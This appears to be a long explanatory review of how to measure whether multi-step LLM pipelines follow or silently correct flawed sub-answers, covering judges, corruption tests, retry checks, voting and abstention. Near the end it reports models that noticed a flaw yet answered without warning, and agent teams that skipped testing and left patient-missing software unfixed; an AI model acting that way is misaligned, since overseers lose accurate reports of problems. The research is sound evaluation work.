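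Three language models judged all 160,000 pieces of reasoning, and Pham and colleagues chose the test set from those on which the judges disagreed. Two people independently labelled every step, and a third helped settle their disagreements. The final set has 437 pieces of reasoning with 2,044 steps. Agreement between the annotators on whether a step was faithful was 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

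The final answer was still right in 49.5% of the pieces of reasoning with at least one unfaithful step (47.3% for the logic questions and 51.6% for the Wikipedia ones), so a right answer is poor evidence of sound steps. These figures may not be typical, since the test set contains only cases that were hard to judge. They also don't measure how often the final answer departed from the steps before it, because an unfaithful step can be true, for example if the model adds a correct fact that isn't in the passages.

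GRACE also gives no follow-through credit. If one step misreads a passage and the next reasons correctly from the misreading, both count as unfaithful because the passages support neither. To measure faithfulness to sub-results, the scorer should compare each claim with the sub-answers, including the wrong ones, and check separately whether the claim is true.

Suppose a sub-answer says that sales fell by 8% when they rose by 8%. The claim "The company had a weak year" would then be false but supported by the sub-answers, so it counts as following the error. "Sales grew" would be true but unsupported, so it counts as a correction, and the scorer can check whether the report mentions the conflict. A report may do both in different paragraphs, so it is better to count the claims of each kind than to put the whole report in one class.

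If a language model does the checking, people should also label a sample. On GRACE's test set, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 score of 81.5 for spotting unfaithful steps. F1 accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100. GPT-5.4 scored 78.5 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.8. Giving Gemma-4-31B a list of error types raised its score from 68.8 to 77.5. Judges would probably do better on ordinary cases, but at these levels their mistakes could easily hide a difference of a few points between two pipelines.

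Another option is an intervention test that checks only whether the output changes in the right direction. Noh and colleagues replaced every carbonate precursor with the corresponding oxide. Carbonates typically need an initial heating step to drive off carbon dioxide, so the new plans should contain fewer heating operations, even though the exact correct plans are unknown.

They tested this on 603 cases with two simplified versions of the operations model. One received the precursors in its prompt, and its heating operations fell by 3.8%, from 945 to 909. The other had been trained to restate the precursors before writing the operations, and its heating operations fell by 10.0%, from 689 to 620. More than three quarters of the plans from each version did not change. Some of those plans may have needed the same amount of heating anyway, so this test is better for comparing two systems than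 for estimating a follow rate.

A scorer can also accept any output that is close enough to a reference answer, but the result depends heavily on the threshold. When Noh and colleagues required close agreement on the precursors and an exact match on the operations, 24.0% of the plans passed. When they instead accepted at least 80% overlap between the operations, in any order, 55.6% passed. Evaluators should fix the threshold before the test and publish it with the score. It must also be strict enough to separate the implied answer from the true one. If a scorer accepts any total within 15% of the target, $193.50 and $216 both count as correct, and the test can't detect whether the final step followed the flawed sub-result.

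### Numbers to report together

No single number describes both how accurate a pipeline is and how it treats its sub-answers. For the 1,000 invented questions, a full report would include:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 77.3% (773 of 1,000) |
| Questions with every sub-answer right | 70.0% (700 of 1,000) |
| Accuracy on those questions | 95.0% (665 of 700) |
| Questions with a masked error | 0 |
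| Follow rate where the implied answer is not the true one | 40.0% (120 of 300), 95% interval 35–46% |
| Silently corrected | 30.0% (90 of 300) |
| Openly corrected | 6.0% (18 of 300) |
| Departed and wrong | 24.0% (72 of 300) |
| Accuracy with true sub-answers | 95.0%, if the last step does as well on the flawed questions as on the rest |
| Bad decompositions and unreadable outputs | 0 |

The counts matter as much as the percentages, because they let readers recalculate the rates and see how few items a follow rate may be based on. The report should also name the model that ran the synthesis step, quote the prompt's rule on correction and state whether the prompt included the original question. A 40% follow rate would mean the model often broke the rule if the prompt banned correction, but it could be what the developer wanted if the prompt encouraged the model to fix mistakes.

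## What can make a faithfulness score misleading?

A follow rate depends on how the synthesis step treats its sub-answers, but the prompt's layout, the choice of questions, the kind of error and how someone reads and labels the outputs can also change it.

### When the last line states the answer

Researchers often test whether a model uses written reasoning by corrupting part of it and measuring how far accuracy falls. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) found that corrupting the last third may do the most damage simply because that part holds the answer, so the result doesn't necessarily show that the most important reasoning is there.

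Worked solutions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, typically end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B each question with its worked solution and asked for the final answer. Accuracy was 97% with the solution intact, 97–98% with the first or middle third corrupted, and 21% with the last third corrupted.

He then removed the answer line, kept the reasoning and repeated the test on 300 problems. Corrupting the last third lowered accuracy from 96% to 92%, a drop of 4 points compared with 76 before. Corrupting the middle now did slightly more damage (6 points). The 19-fold reduction in the drop is approximate, because the tables list the 76-point drop for 100 problems while the text describes matched sets of 300.

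Another experiment varied the steps and the answer line separately:

| Solution in the prompt | Qwen 2.5-3B: right answers | Qwen3-8B: right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right steps, right answer line | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong steps, right answer line | 95% | 99% |
| Right steps, wrong answer line | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong steps, wrong answer line | 2% | 5% |

When the steps were right but the answer line was wrong, the models repeated the wrong answer 56% and 65% of the time. How often they did so also depended on where the wrong answer appeared. Qwen 2.5-7B repeated a wrong answer 59% of the time when that answer was the last step, but only 2% of the time when Garcia moved it to a header above the question.

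The effect weakens in larger models. On the same 100 problems, Qwen 2.5 repeated the wrong last line 59% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. Factors other than size also matter, since two other 14-billion-parameter models, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, repeated it 30% and 48% of the time. Garcia tested nothing larger than 32 billion parameters, so these results don't show how frontier models behave.

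### The same flaw in a list of sub-answers

Suppose the synthesis prompt for the pens lists three sub-answers: 96 pens, $2.25 a pen, and a total of $216. An experimenter changes only the 96 to 86. If the last step just copies the total, it still returns $216 and seems not to use its sub-answers. If the experimenter changes the total instead, the same step returns the new total and seems perfectly faithful. Neither result shows whether the step can calculate a total from a count and a price.

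Garcia recommends three controls for corruption tests:

- **Question-only control.** Ask the question without the reasoning. If accuracy isn't clearly lower, the model may not be using the reasoning at all.
- **Format check.** Record where the text states the final answer.
- **All-position sweep.** Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report every result.

For a synthesis prompt, the developer would first run the last step without any sub-answers. They would then remove only the sub-answer that already gives the final answer, such as the $216 above, and run the step again. Finally, they would edit each remaining sub-answer in turn. Shuffling the list would also help, because if edits to the bottom entry change the final answer most often regardless of which sub-answer is there, position explains part of the score.

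If one sub-answer depends on another, the experimenter also has to decide whether to update both. If the list contains inconsistent sub-answers, such as 86 pens and a total of $216, no final answer can be faithful to both.

### Questions the model can answer alone

If the last step returns $216 whether it is given a count of 96, a count of 86 or no sub-answers, it didn't need the count for this question. That result is weak evidence of what it would do with a question it can't solve without sub-answers.

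Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found large differences of this kind in Gemma-2-9B. They took reasoning that had led to a right answer, changed one step, cut off everything after it and let the model continue. The model ended with a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, where it normally solves 86.5% of problems, and in 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks where it solves 57.9%. Because the two sets had different kinds of edits, Jia and Mu also changed numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's multi-step arithmetic problems, and 64.5% of those continuations ended with a wrong answer. A follow rate measured on easy questions can therefore greatly understate the rate on hard ones.

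The question-only control lets an evaluator report the follow rate separately for questions the last step can solve without the sub-answers and for those it can't. On the 300 invented questions with a flawed sub-answer, the last step followed the sub-answers 120 times, or 40%. Suppose it can solve 180 of the 300 from the question alone. If it follows the sub-answers on 27 of those (15%) and on 93 of the other 120 (77.5%), the overall rate of 40% is far from the rate in either group.

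The control run must let the model write out as much reasoning as the synthesis step does. Qwen 2.5-3B scored 6% in Garcia's question-only condition, but in another of his experiments it solved 49% of 300 GSM8K problems when it wrote out its own steps first. The 6% therefore understates what the model can do without the supplied solution. A single control run can also score too high or too low by chance. For one set of synthetic problems, Garcia ran the control three times and kept the items on which accuracy was below 50%.

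### Injected errors and the model's own

An injected error can be easier to spot than a natural one, just as a count of 9,600 pens looks more obviously wrong than a count of 86. When Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried having language models write the errors in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, the models often produced implausible ones or announced that they were making a mistake.

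A model may catch an injected error, even a plausible one, more easily than its own error, because whatever caused its own error may also affect its check. If it counted 86 pens because it misread the question, it may misread the question again when it checks the count.

Wu and colleagues compared injected errors with natural ones. They trained small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to notice and correct injected errors in four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku. They then tested these models on natural errors from copies of the same models that had trained only on correct working. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 noticed 94% of the injected errors and 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, gemma-3 noticed 83% of the injected errors and 20% of the natural ones. Qwen2.5 noticed 100% and 78%, but it corrected only 40% of the natural errors, compared with 99% of the injected ones.

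The injected errors resembled natural ones. For multiplication, the program that created them could exactly reproduce at least 95% of a sample of natural errors. The two kinds differed in where they occurred, since natural errors appear at the steps that are difficult for the model. However, these models had trained on injected errors, so the gap may be smaller in a model without that training.

In a second, less direct comparison, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) injected errors into GSM8K solutions and showed them to Qwen2.5-7B in a user's message. The model reached the right answer 89.5% of the time, but only 6.4% of the time when shown 172 of its own natural errors in the same way. The natural errors came from harder problems, but excluding the olympiad-level sets raised the figure only to 12.5%, on the remaining 64. Some of these problems may be beyond the model, since it had already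 failed all of them.

Tsui also found that accuracy depends on whether the error appears to come from the user or the model. Across 14 open-weight models, with reasoning switched off in those that offer it, accuracy on the injected GSM8K errors averaged 88% when the error was in the user's message and 18% when the same error was in the model's own unfinished reply. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, scored 97% and 66%. Reasoning models showed little or no gap. Somov and colleagues put the edited checklist in the model's own reply, so follow rates from tests like theirs may be too high for a pipeline that puts sub-answers in the prompt.

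Injected errors also differ in how much evidence against them remains in the prompt. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) predicts that models will recover most often from a miscopied number, because the right value still appears earlier. The prompt contains less evidence against a miscalculated number, and even less if later steps repeat it.

An evaluator can reduce the difference between natural and injected errors by running each sub-question several times and saving the wrong answers. Questions that produce both right and wrong sub-answers are the most useful, because the evaluator can put a saved wrong answer into the prompt knowing that the pipeline makes this mistake but can also avoid it. Injecting a made-up error of similar size for the same questions would then show whether the last step treats the two kinds differently.

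### Judges that miss silent corrections

When code can't classify an output, evaluators often use another model to judge it. Silent corrections are hard for such a judge to detect, because the text ends with the right answer and contains no mention of a problem.

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested judges on 720 correct solutions to maths problems, before and after changing one number in the middle of each and leaving the right final answer in place. Each new number resembled the original, for example with two digits swapped. DeepSeek V4-Flash approved 93% of the solutions both before and after the change. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B approved 98% both times, and a smaller judge trained on DeepSeek-R1's output approved 90% and then 92%. Judges may mistake one altered number in a long solution for a typing error, so they might do better on the short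 output of a synthesis step.

Judges did much better when *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) showed them one step at a time with only the steps before it. The judges couldn't see the final answer, but the models and errors were also different, so the comparison doesn't prove that hiding the answer helps. Some judges also flagged many good steps. The last column below shows what each judge would report if 30% of the steps were bad.

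| Judge | Bad steps flagged | Good steps flagged | Reported share of bad steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 49% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 35% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 catches the most bad steps but gives the least accurate total. When the judges had to find the error in a whole solution, they flagged 40–55% of the flawless solutions. Evaluators should test a judge on good and bad examples before using it.

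The instructions to the judge can matter even more. Jia and Mu used four prompts to label 15,336 continuations that had avoided the injected error, and the share labelled as silently bypassing it ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on the prompt. The distinction is clear enough for humans, since two people who labelled a separate sample of 500 agreed on 97.4% of cases. The main judge's labels matched their consensus on 96% of cases when the question was only whether the error had led to a wrong answer, but on only 76% when the judge also had to separate silent from open correction, mostly because it marked open corrections where the people saw none.

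A rubric can also lack a label for silent corrections. In one rubric that Xiong and colleagues used, the judge chooses between "explicitly corrected" and "consistently followed". The second label includes cases where the model continues as if the misleading element "never appeared", so a model that silently ignores the error is labeled as following it. Comparing the label with the final answer, which the judge also records, can reveal these cases.

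*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) avoids this by asking annotators separately whether the final answer is right and where the first false step is, if there is one. If code compares the final answer with the implied one, the judge only has to decide whether the output names the sub-answer it rejects.

Counts of silent corrections in ordinary outputs should also be read with caution. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for natural errors that models had silently corrected and found them only on questions the model had probably seen in training. The search used a prompted evaluation, which may have missed some.

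### Misread answers and contradictory prompts

Programs that pick out the final answer make mistakes too. In Garcia's tests, Qwen 2.5-7B often put a minus sign in front of its answer, writing −260 for 260. When it had the full correct solution, it solved 65.5% of problems under strict marking and 99% when the sign was ignored. Ignoring the sign also raised the share of wrong answer lines it repeated from 30% to 100%. Its accuracy with a wrong answer line was zero under both rules. Garcia published both sets of figures.

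Some evaluations drop outputs that their software can't parse. *Lie to Me* (2026) excluded up to 58 such answers out of 498 per model. A model that gets 396 of the remaining 440 right scores 90%, or 79.5% if the unparsed answers count as wrong. In a follow-rate test, the unparsed outputs may include some that give both $193.50 and $216, so dropping them can remove some of the most informative cases. It is better to report them as a separate class and read a sample by hand.

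The text around the sub-answers can also distort the score. Garcia first put "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." where the answer line was missing. Qwen 2.5-7B then flipped the sign of 94 out of 100 answers, and its accuracy rose when Garcia corrupted that part of the solution. Three neutral replacements, tested on 500 problems, gave accuracies of 75%, 61% and 70%. Small differences between conditions may therefore come from the replacement text.

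A prompt can also contradict itself, as when Bu and colleagues gave later stages the problem but left in a line saying they didn't have it. A synthesis prompt might include the instruction "use only the sub-answers" and a later one to check the total against the question. A model that returns $216 has followed one instruction and broken the other, so its answer is hard to score. Evaluators can catch most such conflicts by reading the complete prompt for every condition before the run. They can also test a second wording to see how much the score depends on the wording.

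### Small samples and paired tests

Suppose a developer runs the same 100 questions, each with a flawed sub-answer, under two prompts, one of which bans the last step from correcting sub-answers. The last step follows the flawed sub-answer on 40 questions without the ban and on 50 with it. If the two prompts had been run on separate sets of 100 questions, a difference at least this large would occur about 16% of the time if the ban had no effect.

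Using the same questions and the same saved sub-answers for both prompts gives a more sensitive test, because the developer can see which outcomes changed:

| | Followed with the ban | Not followed with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed without the ban** | 36 | 4 |
| **Not followed without the ban** | 14 | 46 |

McNemar's test uses only the 18 questions whose outcome changed. If the ban had no effect, each would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 is

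2 × [C(18,0) + C(18,1) + C(18,2) + C(18,3) + C(18,4)] / 2¹⁸ = 2 × 4,048 / 262,144 ≈ 0.031

Here C(18,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of 18. A result this uneven would occur about 3% of the time by chance, so the ban probably had an effect. But the same totals could also come from 30 changes in one direction and 20 in the other. A split that uneven would occur about 20% of the time by chance, so the evidence would be weak.

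Readers need to check which difference a significance test covers. Garcia gives a *p*-value of 0.022 alongside the 19-fold fall, but it is for the 4-point drop that remained after he removed the answer line, when 18 problems went from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right. A small effect therefore probably remained, but the test doesn't cover the 19-fold fall.

A high *p*-value doesn't show that two conditions are the same, either, since a small test may miss a real difference. Taşaltı and colleagues therefore also gave intervals for the change in approval after they altered a number. These intervals ruled out changes of more than about 1.5 points in either direction for the two larger judges, but only changes of more than about 5 points for the smallest.

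McNemar's test assumes that the items are independent. Three edits to the same question aren't, so an evaluator should use one edit per question or a method that resamples whole questions. Testing many prompts also produces false alarms. Five prompts make ten pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 50%. A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which Mittal and Arike used when comparing their judges. It divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the ten pairs would need a *p*-value below 0.005.

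## If synthesis may not correct, where should errors be caught?

If the last step has to use its sub-answers as given, a wrong one will usually spoil the final answer unless something catches it earlier. Suppose a pipeline needs five sub-answers, its last step never miscalculates, and no errors are masked. For 95% of final answers to be right, each sub-answer can be wrong only about 1.0% of the time, since 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95. If the last step miscalculates 2% of the time, the limit drops to 0.6%.

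If the last step is allowed to correct errors, the sub-answers can be wrong slightly more often. Each can be wrong about 1.6% of the time if the last step repairs 36% of the flawed questions, as in the earlier free-synthesis example, and never makes a right answer wrong.

There are other reasons to look for errors early. Singh and Pawar found that wrong figures were harder to detect once later steps had turned them into prose. Later steps may also repair few errors. *MASIF* (2026), a benchmark of intermediate failures in multi-agent systems, reports that the agent responsible corrected its error almost immediately in 20.3% of cases, while a later agent other than a manager compensated for it in only 1.4%.

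### Check each result and retry the rejected ones

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a simple procedure for catching errors at each step:

1. Generate a result for the current step from the results accepted so far.
2. Check it. If it passes, keep it and go on to the next step.
3. If it fails, try again from the same starting point.
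4. If *R* attempts in a row fail, stop the whole task without an answer.

Let ρ be the highest chance, at any step, that the check rejects an attempt. Let α be the highest error rate among accepted results. Both apply to steps where everything accepted so far is right. A step then gets an accepted result with probability at least 1 − ρ^*R*, and that result is right with probability at least 1 − α. For *N* steps, this gives

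P(every accepted result is right) ≥ [(1 − ρ^*R*)(1 − α)]^*N*

The steps don't have to be independent, because the two limits hold whatever the earlier right results were. With enough retries, ρ^*R* shrinks towards zero and the bound approaches (1 − α)^*N*. To guarantee a success rate of 1 − δ, the error rate among accepted results therefore has to satisfy

α < 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/*N*)

| Steps | Highest error rate among accepted results for 95% reliability |
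|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.05% |

This is a worst-case guarantee, and a system that can repair accepted errors later may do better. But a pipeline that bans late correction is close to the worst case, because an accepted error cannot be fixed later.

Retrying rejected sub-answers leaves fewer questions without an accepted answer, but it doesn't make the accepted answers more accurate. Suppose a model gets a sub-answer right 80% of the time, and the check accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, the check accepts 72 right answers and 2 wrong ones, so 2.7% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model retries the 26 rejected ones with the same chance of success, 2.7% of the newly accepted answers will also be wrong. The share of questions with no accepted answer falls from 26% after one attempt to 7% after two and 2% after three.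 To lower the 2.7% error rate, the developer needs a better model or a stricter check.

The check in this example still helps a lot, because five accepted sub-answers would all be right 87% of the time, compared with only 33% for five unchecked ones. Real checks vary a lot, though. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic verifiers, gives error rates for two. The table shows what those rates would mean for the same model with unlimited retries.

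| Check | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accepted answers that are wrong | All five sub-answers right | Attempts per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10% | 10% | 2.7% | 87% | 1.4 |
| A language model checking MATH-500 answers | 33.6% | 16.2% | 9.1% | 62% | 1.4 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score maths answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.8% | 96% | 2.0 |

The strict checker rejects many good answers, but this only means the pipeline has to make more attempts. The lenient checker requires fewer attempts but lets through far too many errors. The comparison probably makes AceMath look better than it is, because its wrong answers were artificially corrupted and may have been easier to spot than natural ones.

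A pipeline can use fewer attempts than its retry cap allows. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a 100-step task allows 12 attempts per step, or 1,200 in all. If the check rejects half of all attempts and at most 0.02% of accepted results are wrong, the task succeeds more than 95.6% of the time and uses fewer than 200 attempts on average.

The pipeline also has to stop when it runs out of attempts. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, a content filter ended the run and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

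### What the sampling experiments measured

Liu and colleagues note that their experiments don't test the bound. In one, models attempted pairs of unrelated maths problems. Four DeepSeek models solved the second problem 36.2% of the time with no information about the first, 57.2% with an answer to the first in the prompt, and 58.3% with the reasoning as well. These scores count the second problem as solved even if the first answer was wrong. The prompts also gave different instructions, so the 21-point gain can't be attributed to the retained answer.

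Another experiment counted how many arithmetic problems a model solved at least once in 32 attempts. On three-digit addition in base 7, the smallest DeepSeek model solved 8% on the first attempt and 98% within 32. On base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits, it solved none. Retries can help a lot, but only if the model is sometimes right and the check can recognise the right answer.

### Let code do the checking where it can

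Ordinary software can check some steps with very little computation. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, had a program test each equation as a model wrote it. When the two sides didn't match, the program cut off whatever followed, added a note that the line was wrong, and let the model continue. They tested this on 2,700 symbolic maths problems.

| Model | Right without checks | Right with checks |
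|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% |

Each check took about 25 milliseconds of CPU time, and the models wrote 6–7% more text. The gains came from answers where the program found an error.

In the pens example, such a program would catch "12 × 8 = 86". It wouldn't catch "12 × 6 = 72" from a model that had misread the size of the boxes, because that equation is true. Elimelech and colleagues note that it also misses wrong strategies and errors in prose.

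### Vote on every step

Voting can make accepted results more accurate, because a result has to win a vote among several independent attempts instead of passing one check. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting in a system called MAKER to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made every one correctly.

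Each call to gpt-4.1-mini received the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move. It returned one move and the new position. MAKER kept asking until one reply was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the winning position to the next step. If each reply is right with probability *p* and all wrong replies agree with each other, the right reply wins by a margin of *k* votes with probability

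1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

Suppose *p* is 99.9%. Without voting, the chance of a million right moves in a row is practically zero. That chance rises to about 35% with a margin of two votes and 99.9% with a margin of three. The margin needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

MAKER also discarded replies that were malformed or longer than 750 tokens. The model's error rate was around 1 in 1,000 for short replies but about 1 in 10 for those over roughly 700 tokens. When Meyerson and colleagues kept long replies and repaired malformed ones, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps. A malformed or overlong reply was therefore a useful warning sign, even when the right move was unknown.

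The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The prompt supplies the strategy, so there is no need to work out how to divide the task. The steps are tiny and about equally hard, and each has one right answer that a program can match exactly. The position of the disks also contains everything needed for the next step. Most mistakes were random. In two runs on the same 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times. Even so, one step of the full run took 18 rounds of voting.

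Voting lowers accuracy when a wrong reply is the most likely one. If *p* is 40%, the formula gives the right reply only a 23% chance of winning by three votes. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. With 12 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes 168 moves, and o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few of them. Step-by-step voting solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with 11 pieces a side and 16% with 12.

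The remedy was to have the model work out several moves ahead whenever its replies disagreed, so that a bad move might lead to a visible contradiction. This raised the success rates to 100% and 56%, but it also gives each step more to work with than the strictest decomposition allows.

Different models found different steps hard in that puzzle, so a mixed panel might help there. But on factual questions, models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, fewer than the best single model (90.5%). At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

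### Withhold the answer when two methods disagree

A pipeline can also compare its final answer with a direct answer to the original question. If the pipeline returns $193.50 and a direct call returns $216, it can reply "I don't know". The pipeline uses the direct answer only to detect possible errors, never to replace the answer implied by its intermediate answers.

In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,433 multi-step factual questions. Each model answered from memory, once directly and once through sub-questions whose wording people had verified, and abstained if the two answers conflicted.

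They scored the method on how well it detected wrong direct answers. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from Wikipedia, 73.7% of GPT-5.1's direct answers were right. Judging from the published scores, disagreement flagged about two thirds of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. On CRAG, another of the six question sets, disagreement flagged only about two fifths of the wrong answers, because GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer both ways. Asking the model whether it was sure worked better there, and combining the two methods worked best.

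False alarms were much more common with a small model. Across the six question sets, the method would have withheld 2–16% of GPT-5.1's right answers and 20–63% of Qwen3-8B's. (These rates follow from the published ratios of consistent to inconsistent right answers, for the version that puts all the sub-questions in one prompt.)

Abstaining can be better than switching to the direct answer because both answers may be wrong, as they were in 67% of the disagreements that Madhwal and colleagues analysed for the strongest models.

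People had verified every decomposition, so the experiment doesn't show whether disagreement would reveal a bad one. It plausibly would, since a direct answer doesn't depend on the pipeline's choice of sub-questions.

### Object without overwriting

A middle rule would let the last step report an error without changing the answer. For the pens, it could work like this:

1. A program multiplies the sub-answers and records the implied answer, $193.50.
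2. A model sees the original question, the sub-answers and the $193.50. It can't change the total, but it can write an objection, such as "The count should be 96, because 12 × 8 = 96."
3. If there is an objection, the pipeline runs that sub-question again or sends the case to a person. Any new sub-answer goes back through the program.

The final answer then always follows from the recorded sub-answers because the program does the calculation, as it did in the tool experiment by Somov and colleagues. The model can still object to errors it notices, and an evaluator can count those objections separately from the score. Showing the model the original question matters because a reviewer without it has little to check against, as the re-grounding experiments showed.

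There seems to be no published test of this complete rule. The closest evidence is on whether models point out mistakes in their input. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on maths problems with planted flaws. The models reported 4–40.5% of the flaws without being asked to check, and 53.5–77.9% when the prompt told them to. The change was largest for o4-mini, from 4.0% to 74.2%.

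The prompt should explicitly ask for objections, because merely allowing them would probably miss most errors. The models were worst at reporting mistakes inside a partial solution, which is the case most like a flawed sub-answer. Some models also found a flaw but didn't mention it. In one problem, Mariah used a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which is 91 yards, but the text also gave the amount as 182 yards. DeepSeek-R1 went over this contradiction repeatedly in its reasoning, then gave a final answer based on 182 yards without a warning. These models are all from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

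The study doesn't measure how often models object to problems that are fine. Other work suggests that such false alarms could be a serious drawback. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), models reviewing text written by the same model reported 374 real errors and 1,106 false ones, while models reviewing a different model's text reported 771 real and 1,988 false. A specially trained monitor did much better in *AgentForesight* (2026), raising false alarms on 4 of 169 sound runs of multi-agent systems.

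### Someone has to be responsible for checking

Forbidding the last step to fix errors could lead every step to leave checking to the others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues found something similar in teams of Claude agents (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026). A single agent, or a manager with eight programmers, had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but meeting both requirements was impossible.

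Software from the teams caught fewer cases, by about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Agents in the Mythos Preview teams were less likely to test the complete system and less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it.

Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher on average. The gap shrank to 4 points after Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for differences in testing, discovering and fixing. These behaviours statistically account for 84% of the original gap, though this kind of analysis can't prove they caused it. The link was weaker in a second task, building a news recommender.

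This failure differs from a wrong sub-answer because each programmer's part could work as specified while the whole system missed patients. But the attempted remedies are relevant to a rule about objections. One version required programmers to report any safety concern to the manager, who would decide what to do, though a duty to report problems is of little use if nobody looks for them. This remedy is close to objecting without overwriting, and neither it nor having agents review each other's work reliably closed the gap on the sepsis task.

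The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it. A pipeline that bans late correction could adopt part of this remedy by having one step check the complete result and allowing it to send a sub-answer back. No one has tested whether this works as well as letting the agent make the change itself.

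### Calls, delay and false alarms

The methods have different costs:

| Method | Extra work | Delay | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check and retry | One check per attempt, plus retries (1.4–2.0 attempts per step in the examples above) | Retries at a step run one after another | One more attempt |
| Equation checks by code | No extra model calls; 6–7% more text | About 25 milliseconds per check, while the model keeps writing | The model redoes a sound step |
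| Voting with a margin of three | At least three calls per step | Small if the calls run in parallel | More votes |
| Abstaining on disagreement | 5.6–5.9 times the tokens of a direct answer | The direct call can run alongside the pipeline | The user loses a right answer |
| Open objection | One review call | One call at the end, plus any rerun | A needless rerun, or a person's time |

A pipeline that already answers sub-questions would need less extra computation for abstention than the table suggests, because it would add only the direct call and a comparison. A review call can also be long. On the easier problems in Li and colleagues' experiment, answers to flawed problems with an instruction to check were 1.1 to 3.1 times as long as answers to the original problems.

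False alarms become a bigger problem as the sub-answers improve. Suppose a reviewer objects to 80% of questions with a wrong sub-answer and 10% of those without one. If 300 of 1,000 questions have a wrong sub-answer, the reviewer raises 240 justified objections and 70 false ones. If only 50 do, it raises 40 justified objections and 95 false ones, so most of the reruns it triggers are wasted.
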